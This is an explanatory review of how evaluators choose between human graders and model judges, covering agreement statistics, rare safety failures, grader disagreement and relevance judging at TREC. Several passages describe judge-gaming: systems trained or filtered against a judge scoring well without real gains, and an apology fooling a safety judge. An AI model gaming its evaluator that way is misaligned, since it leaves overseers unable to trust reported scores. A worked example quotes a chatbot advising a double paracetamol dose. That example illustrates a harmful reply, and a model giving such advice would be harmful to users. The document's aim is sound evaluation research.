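# Choosing between human graders and model judges for subjective and safety-critical criteria

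## Human graders, model judges and how their agreement is measured

Developers of AI systems, and the companies and regulators that rely on them, need to know how good the systems' outputs are. A program can check some outputs by running code or comparing a sum with the right answer, but most of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. Whether a summary is coherent, or whether medical advice could hurt someone who follows it, is a matter of judgement, so evaluators use human graders or model judges. A human grader is a person who reads and grades outputs. A model judge is a language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots, which evaluators prompt or train to grade another system's outputs. It is also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or autograder.

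Human graders and model judges both grade against a criterion, which is a single quality such as relevance or safety. A criterion, such as how enjoyable a story is, is subjective if competent people can disagree about it without any of them being mistaken. A criterion is safety-critical if an undetected failure can lead to serious harm, and some criteria are both subjective and safety-critical.

### Scoring one output, or choosing between two

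Human graders and model judges do nearly the same thing with an output. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave three certified English teachers and four language models the same 400 short stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an early language model. Both groups got the same instructions and questions, such as how well the sentences fit together on a scale from 1 to 5. The teachers read each story and picked a number. The models received the instructions, story and question as text and wrote a free reply, from which a simple script extracted the number. This can fail when the reply contains no rating. ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate how enjoyable a story was, saying it could not experience enjoyment, and the researchers asked again until it gave a grade.

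Scoring a single output in this way depends on a rubric, the written instructions for what earns each grade. In the other common format, the grader sees two answers to the same question and decides which is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for both formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. For pairs, they instruct the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and depth, disregard the length and order of the answers, explain its view briefly, and finish with A, B or a tie. For single answers, they ask for a short explanation and a score out of 10.

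Comparing answers in pairs brings out small differences that a score out of 10 can miss, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 1,225 for fifty. The order of the answers can also affect the judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Single scores tend to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model, but they are still the natural choice for safety, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

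### How model judges came into use

The use of models as judges spread in the spring of 2023, and its founding results concern models that are now long outdated. In March, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) tested ChatGPT as a grader of machine-written text, including news summaries. At the end of that month, The Vicuna Team (2023) announced a chatbot that reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The systematic study by Zheng and colleagues grew out of that announcement and appeared in June.

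In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and a human grader agreed on 85% of comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Two human graders agreed with each other on 81%. These results made model judging respectable, and the 85% is the best-known figure in its favour. Both figures leave out ties, which removes the closest calls, so the 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%. Guessing would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. The study measured general preference between chatbot answers, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into one judgement, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that it "largely neglects safety".

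### Agreement beyond luck

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same label. As the MT-Bench figures show, it means little until one knows what luck alone would have produced. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but kept the same label frequencies. With two labels, $p_e$ is the product of the two graders' shares of "unsafe" plus the product of their shares of "safe". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If both graders call half the outputs unsafe, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. When the scale has several grades, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement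 than a 1 against a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of graders. It can be calculated when some grades are missing, and it works for both ordered scales and unordered labels. It compares how much graders disagree on the same output with how much they would disagree if all the grades were randomly shuffled among the outputs. Alpha is 1 when the graders never disagree and 0 when they disagree as much as expected by chance.

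Grades with low agreement can still separate two systems when averaged over many outputs. Chiang and Lee's three teachers hardly agreed on which stories were enjoyable, with an alpha of 0.08 for the human-written stories and −0.21 for those by GPT-2. Yet their average scores over 200 stories were 3.78 for the human-written ones and 2.59 for GPT-2's. Such grades are too unreliable for deciding whether a particular output should go out to users, which is often the question in safety-critical work.

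The first broad comparison of model judges with people on these measures was JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, assembled from 20 existing datasets and more than 70,000 graded items. It too is now dated, since its 11 models are from 2024 or earlier. Agreement varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa against the human labels was 0.84 for picking the output that follows an instruction, but 0.58 on items that researchers had built to fool model judges. On a dataset about the safety of answers to medical questions, the six models that gave usable replies most often across the benchmark scored between −0.03 and 0.01.

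Part of that last result came from the procedure. Models often refused to grade medical material or wrote an explanation instead, and the researchers replaced every invalid reply with a random label. GPT-4o gave a valid grade only 35% of the time, so its score near zero is weak evidence of how well it judges. But invalid replies cannot fully explain the low scores, because Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemini-1.5 gave valid grades 96 or 97% of the time and scored no better.

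More recent judges do better on comparable material. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compared three models with a human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Agreement with the consensus still varied widely across the seven criteria, from 0.34 to 1.00 for a single model, so an average over criteria is a poor guide to agreement on any one of them.

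### Which humans?

All these figures use human graders as the standard, but graders differ in training and expertise. Crowd graders have no special training and usually work through an online marketplace. Expert graders know the field, but the literature uses "expert" loosely. For example, the 58 "expert-level" graders of MT-Bench were mostly graduate students.

Crowd grades need quality control before use. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgements about duration, describes a typical procedure. The researchers admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% on earlier jobs, required at least five seconds per task and collected five grades for each. They then estimated each worker's competence, dropped unreliable answers and repeated the process until alpha reached 0.6. This removes careless work, but it also raises agreement by removing people who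 disagree. That is harmless where a right answer exists but questionable on a subjective criterion, where the dissenters may have a different view.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of experts, crowd workers and models. All three graded the same 200 conversations, in which one person shares a trouble and another offers support, on 21 qualities. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between experts and crowd workers. Crowd workers also gave higher average grades than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. The model tended to agree with the experts on the qualities where the experts agreed with each other, such as whether the supporter asked questions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*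 (2026) found the same pattern when it repeated text-coding tasks from published research. Agreement between models and the human coders rose and fell with agreement among the coders, and agreement for the 165 crowd workers stayed below both.

In JUDGE-BENCH, by contrast, models were closer to non-experts than to experts on graded scales. But its expert and non-expert grades came mostly from different datasets, so the tasks differed as well as the graders. The comparison on identical conversations therefore deserves more weight. Crowd grades are also not always a weak standard. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, an independent expert regraded 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and matched the majority on 88.3% of them, a kappa of 0.73. Individual crowd workers agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.47, but taking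 the majority among screened workers cancelled much of their individual error. Kumar and colleagues found no such gain from averaging on empathy. Crowd workers seem to apply a different standard from the experts there, and averaging cannot remove an error that most graders share.

### When failures are rare

Nearly all outputs in safety evaluations are safe, which distorts most of these measures. Suppose a human grader and a model judge each read the same 1,000 responses. Each flags 20 as unsafe, with 5 flagged by both.

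| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Human: safe | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 970 responses, a raw agreement of 97%. If the human grader is right, the judge has missed 15 of the 20 unsafe responses. Raw agreement is still high because 965 of the 970 agreements are on safe responses, which are easy to agree on and make up almost the whole sample. A judge that flagged nothing would have a slightly higher raw agreement, 98%.

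Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which here is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9608. This gives a kappa of 0.0092 divided by 0.0392, or about 0.23, while the judge that flags nothing gets exactly 0. However, kappa does not measure missed harms, and it changes with the share of unsafe outputs in the sample. A much better judge that catches 90% of unsafe outputs and passes 95% of safe ones has a kappa of 0.85 on a sample that is half unsafe, but only about 0.40 on a sample that is 2% unsafe, even though its error rates on safe and unsafe outputs are the same in both.

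In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human graders on one kind of violation and about zero on two others. The paper attributes the near-zero values largely to the rarity of those violations, since a few disagreements on rare cases can lower kappa sharply. That may be right, but a judge that missed every violation would also score about zero, so readers need the underlying counts to distinguish the two explanations.

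*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa, so that readers can spot a low kappa caused by lopsided labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently and stay high when one label dominates. For a rare and serious failure, these alternatives are more misleading than kappa. In the example above, a judge that misses three in four unsafe responses still scores 0.94 on PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one, and 0.97 on AC1.

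Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that it passes. Unsafe outputs that the grader passes are missed harms, and safe outputs that it flags are false alarms. Neither measure depends on how common unsafe outputs are, as long as the kinds of unsafe output in the sample stay the same.

| | Judge in the example | Judge that flags nothing |
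|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 97% | 98% |
| PABAK | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 0% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 100% |

However, sensitivity is estimated only from the unsafe responses. If a sample of 1,000 contains 20 of them, a measured sensitivity of 25% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose combining the pair into one number, either their average, called balanced accuracy, or their sum minus one, known as Youden's J. The argument for J is that if two systems differ in their true rate of violations, the difference a judge measures between them is the true difference multiplied by J. With the judge in the example, whose J is 0.23, a real gap of ten percentage points would be measured as about 2.3. The same arithmetic lets an evaluator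 correct a measured failure rate. In one of their cases, two judges graded 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. The first missed 20 and raised 133 false alarms; the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which suits Collot and colleagues' purpose of comparing systems. It suits a safety-critical criterion less well, because a missed harm can be far worse than a false alarm. In another of their cases, the judge with the higher balanced accuracy catches 25% of violations and the other catches 20%. Neither would be fit to screen anything dangerous, but this is clear only from the sensitivity itself.

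Collot and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha show whether two graders are consistent, when what matters is whether the judge is correct. Kumar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that scores that treat one set of labels as the truth are misleading for subjective qualities, and that it is more informative to compare the judge with how well experts agree among themselves. Which view is right depends mostly on the criterion. Sensitivity and specificity have a clear meaning where careful checking can establish that an output is unsafe. But when experts' agreement with each other on a quality is 0.3, there is no correct answer to count errors against. A judge that also reaches 0.3 may be doing as well as a person could, though a statistical test is needed to show whether it can replace one.

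### Consistent grades and correct grades

Reliability is whether a grader gives the same grade when it grades the same thing again. Chiang and Lee checked it by having each of three models grade every story three times. The weakest, T0, gave three identical grades for at most a tenth of the stories on any question. Newer judges' verdicts also vary when nothing in the prompt changes, and the wording of the rubric can affect them too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a verdict flips when someone rewrites the safety policy in the prompt, and subtracts the flips that occur anyway between identical runs. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewriting by this measure, but the kappa between its verdicts before and after was only moderate, because its verdicts also changed when the policy stayed the same.

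A grade is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. A judge that passes every output is perfectly reliable but has no validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. They point out that researchers have mostly defended model judges by showing that the judges' grades correlate with human grades, which is only one kind of evidence for validity. A judge can pass that test while mixing up criteria. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that GPT-4 marked summaries down on one quality for faults in another, and gave full marks for consistency to every summary from one system.

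Human graders and model judges are sometimes given different tasks. In SummEval, a standard set of graded news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries in view. Chehbouni and colleagues found that later studies of model judges used scales ending at 3, 10 or 100, showed the summaries singly or in pairs, and in one case gave no definition of fluency. These differences make agreement between human and model grades hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

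Human grades need the same scrutiny. For part of their material, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six qualities, these ratings agreed more closely with the crowd's grades (median weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts' grades (0.11). The researchers warn that politeness may have inflated both sets of ratings. But if the aim is to learn whether people feel understood, the experts are not obviously the right standard, and a model judge that agrees closely with them would have the same weakness.

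## Sorting the criteria before choosing a grader

No grader suits every criterion, so an evaluator has to sort the criteria first. A criterion can be subjective, safety-critical, both or neither, so it isn't enough to separate matters of taste, such as style, from serious matters, such as safety.

The style of an answer is usually only subjective. The safety of a drug dose is usually only safety-critical, since pharmacists agree that ten times the maximum is too much. The tone of a reply to a suicidal user is both, because counsellors may differ over whether it sounds caring or patronising, and a bad reply could contribute to a death. Whether an answer keeps to a word limit is neither, and a program can check it.

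A criterion's subjectivity affects who should grade it and how many graders the evaluator needs, while the danger of a failure affects how many missed failures the evaluator can tolerate.

### One answer, four grades

Suppose a user with a headache has taken two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, the most the packet allows at one time, and asks a chatbot whether to double the dose next time. The chatbot says it is sorry to hear about the headache, claims that a normal dose is often too weak for a bad one, and suggests taking four tablets with plenty of water.

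This reply is relevant and coherent, and many readers would like its friendly, brief style. But it tells someone to take twice the maximum dose of a drug that can destroy the liver in overdose. On a scale from 1 to 5, a grader might give it 5 for relevance, 5 for coherence, 4 for style and 1 for safety, an average of 3.75. A stiff, slightly rambling reply that tells the user to stay within the packet dose might get 4, 4, 2 and 5, which also averages 3.75. The averages alone don't show which reply might put the user in hospital.

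Grading each criterion separately also shows where a model judge can be trusted. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of machine-written explanations of software failures, compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations. The judges and the people agreed closely on the criteria about causes and actions. They agreed less on brevity, where the people also disagreed among themselves and the judges were more lenient.

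### Five questions to ask of each criterion

1. Whose judgement makes a grade right: the readers', an expert's, or that of whoever wrote the policy? Or does a checkable fact settle it?
2. Do competent people agree on the grade?
3. Can a grader read the answer off the text?
4. How rare is a failure, and how costly is a missed one?
5. Will anyone train or select a system against the grade?

Criteria differ in whose judgement counts. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive labelling, graders give their own views, and the result is a survey of beliefs. In prescriptive labelling, graders apply the one view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. Style usually calls for descriptive labelling, so the evaluator needs graders from the intended audience,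 and a model judge can replace them only after it has been shown to predict their grades. A company's content policy calls for prescriptive labelling. A model judge is a natural candidate there because the task is to apply a written text, and the people who wrote the policy can settle hard cases.

Some criteria need to be split before they can be sorted. In the painkiller example, a grader can check the packet to see whether four tablets are too many. But a pharmacist or doctor needs to judge whether the chatbot should first have asked about liver disease, or about cold remedies that also contain paracetamol.

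**Agreement.** If competent people nearly always give the same grade, one careful grader is enough, and a model judge has a clear standard to match. If they often differ, the evaluator needs several graders and should report how their grades split, because a single grade depends heavily on who gave it.

Criteria differ in how much of the evidence a grader needs is in the reply itself. A grader can judge coherence from the reply alone, but needs the user's question to judge relevance. The safety of a dose depends on medical facts that the reply may not contain, and only the user knows whether they felt helped. Model judges are most reliable when the prompt contains all the evidence, so an evaluator who wants one to check doses should supply the drug's leaflet. Without it, a judge that has the same wrong information about the dose as the chatbot will pass the error. Defenders of model judges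 reply that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but Chehbouni and colleagues maintain that being weak at a task can still make a model a poor judge of it.

**Rarity.** Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed human evaluations in 284 papers on machine-written text. Among the papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170. If one reply in 500 is dangerous, human graders who read a random sample of 170 have about a 71% chance ($0.998^{170}$) of seeing no dangerous replies. A model judge can read every reply, which is the best practical argument for using one on a safety-critical criterion. But the evaluator must first check the judge's sensitivity on known failures, because a judge that misses them will also report that nothing is wrong.

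The cost of a miss determines how suspicious a grader should be. Let $p$ be the probability that a reply is unsafe, $C_m$ the cost of a missed harm and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Passing the reply has an expected cost of $pC_m$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a harm is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the grader should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. A judge that flags only what it rates "probably unsafe" is far too lenient for such a criterion. For style, where both mistakes are about equally bad, a threshold near 50% is reasonable.

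**Training and selection.** A developer may train a chatbot on a judge's grades, or try fifty versions and release the one with the best score. Both methods favour answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that models trained this way may learn to score well with the judge rather than reflect people's actual values. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family, and that using related models for training and evaluation makes this bias worse. They also cite a study in which adding an apology could lead a safety judge to pass unsafe text. A chatbot trained against such a judge might learn to apologise and recommend a doctor while still suggesting an unsafe dose of four tablets.

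The evaluator should therefore keep a final check that was not used in training, done by people or by a judge from another model family. Human grades need the same protection. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that some companies get more data than others and that participants can choose which results to disclose.

Applied to the painkiller reply, the first four questions give these starting points:

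| Criterion | Whose judgement counts | Do people agree? | Is it in the text? | Missed failure | Grader to start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The user's | Mostly, for so direct a question | Yes, with the question | Cheap | Model judge, checked against people |
| Coherence | Any careful reader's | Mostly, for so short a reply | Yes | Cheap | Model judge, checked against people |
| Style | The intended readers' | Often not | Partly; the rest is the reader's reaction | Cheap | Several readers |
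| Safety: dose | None; the packet limit settles it | Yes | Only with the leaflet | Rare, possibly fatal | Model judge or program with the leaflet, tested on known failures |
| Safety: omissions | A pharmacist's or doctor's | Less than on the dose | No | Rare, possibly fatal | Expert graders |

The fifth question depends on the developer. If the chatbot was trained on a particular judge's grades, that judge should not be the only grader in any row.

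### Disagreement as noise or information

When people disagree about a grade, the evaluator needs to know why. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when graders must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions and more graders reduce noise, but treating signal the same way discards information.

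If two graders apply the same policy and reach different verdicts, either one of them has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and the evaluator should fix the problem. But two readers may disagree about whether a reply is too chatty without either being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated chatbot answers or chose between them. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

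*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on safety. The researchers selected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 graders in the United States, balanced by age group and by race or ethnicity, and later removed 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each graded every conversation, whereas most datasets have three to five graders per item. The graders answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar matters, and a single "yes" made a grader's overall verdict on that conversation unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

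In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 graders called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. The share calling it unsafe was 36% among the 25 White graders and 70% among the 23 Black graders. If three graders decided by majority vote, the verdict would depend largely on whom the evaluator hired. A panel drawn from the White graders would call the reply unsafe roughly 30% of the time, and a panel drawn from the Black graders would do so nearly 80% of the time.

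That conversation was chosen as an illustration, and the general pattern is less simple. Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 graders from the United States and India. After holding other traits constant, they found that race or ethnicity alone made little clear difference to the ratings. Combinations of traits mattered more. For example, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White graders to see a problem. The largest differences were between phases of data collection, which used different graders and some different conversations. An evaluator therefore cannot predict a grader's verdict from one demographic label, but a narrow pool of graders can still miss what other people would notice.

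Expert graders do not remove the problem. Each DICES conversation also has a safety label from an in-house expert, which five others verified. The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of conversations. The expert saw a danger that the majority did not in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Part of the gap may come from majority voting, which labels a conversation "safe" even if 40% of graders see a danger. A lower threshold, such as one grader in five, may be better for safety-critical criteria.

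In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a diverse pool of graders flagged generated images that reflected social biases but that experts had rated safe. The experts flagged some violent images that the diverse pool had passed, so neither group's labels can simply replace the other's.

A model judge can also agree with graders overall while disagreeing with some groups of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether replacing one of three human labels with a judge's label noticeably lowers agreement. On DICES, Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed when all the graders were pooled. Only Gemma also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed with Latinx graders. Aroyo and colleagues had found that Latinx graders agreed with one another more than other graders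 did, which may have made a mismatch easier to detect. Agreement among all the DICES graders was low, with an alpha of about 0.20, the minimum at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test, so the pooled passes are modest evidence in the judges' favour.

This does not prove that every disagreement in DICES is sincere. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate differences of belief from mistakes, poor task design and unclear conversations. The data may also be missing some sincere dissenters, because Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable graders partly among those who disagreed unusually often. They did inspect those graders' answers before removing anyone.

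The answer format can create disagreement too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of forcing a choice from real differences of interpretation and lapses of attention. A grader who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable must still pick one, and people and model judges may pick differently. The paper proposes letting graders mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. In a comparison of five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's method. For style or tone, either format is an easy way to find out whether graders hold opposing views or are just breaking ties.

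### Did model judges arrive before the evidence?

If human grades are this hard to interpret, a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret too. This point is central to Chehbouni and colleagues' argument that enthusiasm for model judges is premature. They examine four assumptions about these judges: that they can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale, and cost little.

On the first assumption, they object that the human grades used to validate judges often come from studies with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. On capability, they cite evidence that judges substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt. Researchers have also rarely tested whether judges' plausible explanations reflect how they reached their grades. The third assumption is harder to defend when models are trained against the grade. On cost, Chehbouni and colleagues point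 to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that researchers also welcomed as cheap and scalable before data quality declined and its low pay drew criticism.

Theirs is a position paper based on a selective reading of the literature, but a later count supports their claim that model judges were adopted faster than they were validated. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used model judges. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with a model judge, only 254 (37%) compared it with human graders. Some of the others may have relied on earlier validation. But 179 papers used both human graders and a model judge without comparing them, and in about three-quarters of these, both graded at least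 one of the same criteria, so a comparison was usually possible.

The case for model judges rests on results like the MT-Bench figures. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) summarises this case too broadly when it says that well-prompted judges match or exceed the agreement between human graders in subjective domains. The studies it lists include JUDGE-BENCH, where agreement varied widely between tasks.

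Human grading has validity problems of its own, so it is unfair to hold model judges to an ideal that people do not meet. Mei and colleagues checked whether papers reported 20 basic details of their human evaluations, and the median paper reported seven. About half gave the graders' instructions, and about half of those with more than one grader reported how well the graders agreed. None used a statistical calculation to choose the sample size. The reviewers' own agreement on yes-or-no questions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51. Poor reporting does not prove poor grading, but readers cannot trust human grades as a standard without knowing how they were produced.

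Human voters may also reward the wrong qualities in an answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictors using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without understanding the answers. The result does not show that appearance swayed the voters, because better answers may also be longer or better laid out.

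The reply works against anyone who treats human grades as the truth, but it does not validate model judges. If the human grades are poor, a judge's agreement with them proves little, as Chehbouni and colleagues already argue. They do not want to abandon judges either, and think judges could spare people from grading traumatic material. Both sides' arguments imply that evaluators need evidence for each criterion that the grade measures the right thing, whether a person or a model gives it.

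Chen and colleagues suggest testing a judge's validity by checking whether it keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the graded quality unchanged, and changes it when a small edit alters that quality. For the painkiller reply, the evaluator could change "four tablets" to "two tablets" and see whether the safety grade rises, then restore the dose, rewrite the reply as a bulleted list and see whether the grade stays low. The same test works on human graders, and it doesn't require people to agree on the original reply because the packet determines the right answer. Style has no such reference, so the evaluator still has to ask readers which version they prefer.

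## Relevance, coherence, style and creativity

Model judges match human graders most closely on relevance and coherence, and least closely on creativity. Their errors also differ by criterion, so a fix that works for relevance may not help with style.

### Relevance

A relevance grade records how well a text serves a stated need. Most of the evidence about relevance grading comes from research on search engines, which has depended on human labels for decades. To compare search systems, researchers give them all the same requests. Human graders, called assessors, then read the documents each system finds and label how well each document meets the request. Researchers use these labels to score and rank the systems. The best-known comparison of this kind is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has supported for more than thirty years.

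At TREC 2025, assessors graded each document from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a request it covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about sport's effect on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. An essay on sport as a mirror of society earned a 2 because it covered one part. A passage on scholarships, racial integration and the money in sport earned a 4 because it covered about four.

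Assessors often disagree about such labels. But rankings of systems can stay fairly stable when one set of qualified assessors replaces another, according to research by Voorhees cited in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026). The dispute is about whether rankings also stay stable when a model judge replaces the assessors.

The case for model labels rests largely on *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). It tested UMBRELA, an open reproduction of a relevance judge from Microsoft's Bing search engine, and compared the ranking from UMBRELA's labels with the ranking from the assessors' labels. The usual measure of such a match is Kendall's tau:

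$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0. The share of pairs in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$.

For 75 systems, Kendall's tau between the ranking from UMBRELA's judgments and the fully manual ranking was 0.89, so the two disagreed on the order of roughly one pair of systems in eighteen. The study also tested two ways of combining human assessors with the model, but neither matched the manual ranking noticeably better than the model did alone. The study concluded that UMBRELA could replace assessors for comparing whole systems.

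Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, broadly confirmed the figure but rejected the conclusion. Some of the 75 systems were so poor that almost any judge would put them near the bottom, which raises tau without showing that the judge can tell good systems apart. When Clarke and Dietz removed the bottom 15, tau fell to 0.84. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) cites another analysis where tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20. Some individual errors were also large. One system scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with the assessors'.

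Their more serious objection is circularity, which arises when a system uses the same model as its judge, or a similar one, to choose its output. Clarke and Dietz imitated this by having UMBRELA re-sort the systems' search results before it graded them. The assessors' labels showed that re-sorting made the results better. But UMBRELA's scores for the altered systems were biased, especially near the top, and its ranking drifted away from the human one:

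| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Top 60, with the judge built in | 0.63 | 19% |
| Top 10, with the judge built in | 0.38 | 31% |

A developer choosing between the best two or three systems would be relying on the last row.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li et al., 2026) took the idea further with CRUCIBLE, a system that writes reports with citations. The judge was AutoARGUE, which looks in each report for key facts that assessors have listed by hand and checks whether each citation supports its sentence. CRUCIBLE ran its draft sentences through the judge's citation check and dropped those that failed, which raised its citation score by 18 to 20%. When the researchers combined such filters with the assessors' list of facts, CRUCIBLE scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They then compared one such report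 with one from the basic system and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy.

Two reports are too few to settle how much of the gain was real, but results from TREC 2025 give a better idea. In one part of the conference, where a model judge checked the citations, the filter raised CRUCIBLE's score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the judge scored its variants almost the same. In another part, where people did the checking, the variants' scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the people could distinguish methods that the judge scored as nearly perfect. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example when a developer picks the same popular model as the evaluator or reuses a published prompt because it works well.

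The most recent results from TREC support both sides. Upadhyay and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label documents for 22 requests that assessors had also labelled. The models' labels and the assessors' labels produced similar rankings of 46 search systems. On one standard measure, the same two systems came first and second in both rankings, but the system that came fourth with the assessors' labels came eighth with the models'. Agreement was weaker for individual requests.

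Agreement on individual documents was poor. In a separate task, research groups submitted 36 sets of automatic labels. The best set exactly matched the assessors' grades for 34% of documents, with a kappa of 0.21. Another matched 32% but had a kappa of 0.01, barely better than chance. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is a strict test, and the instructions may have made it stricter. The organisers' prompt included an instruction to lower a grade by one or two points if a passage contained irrelevant material, but the published description of the human scale has no such rule.

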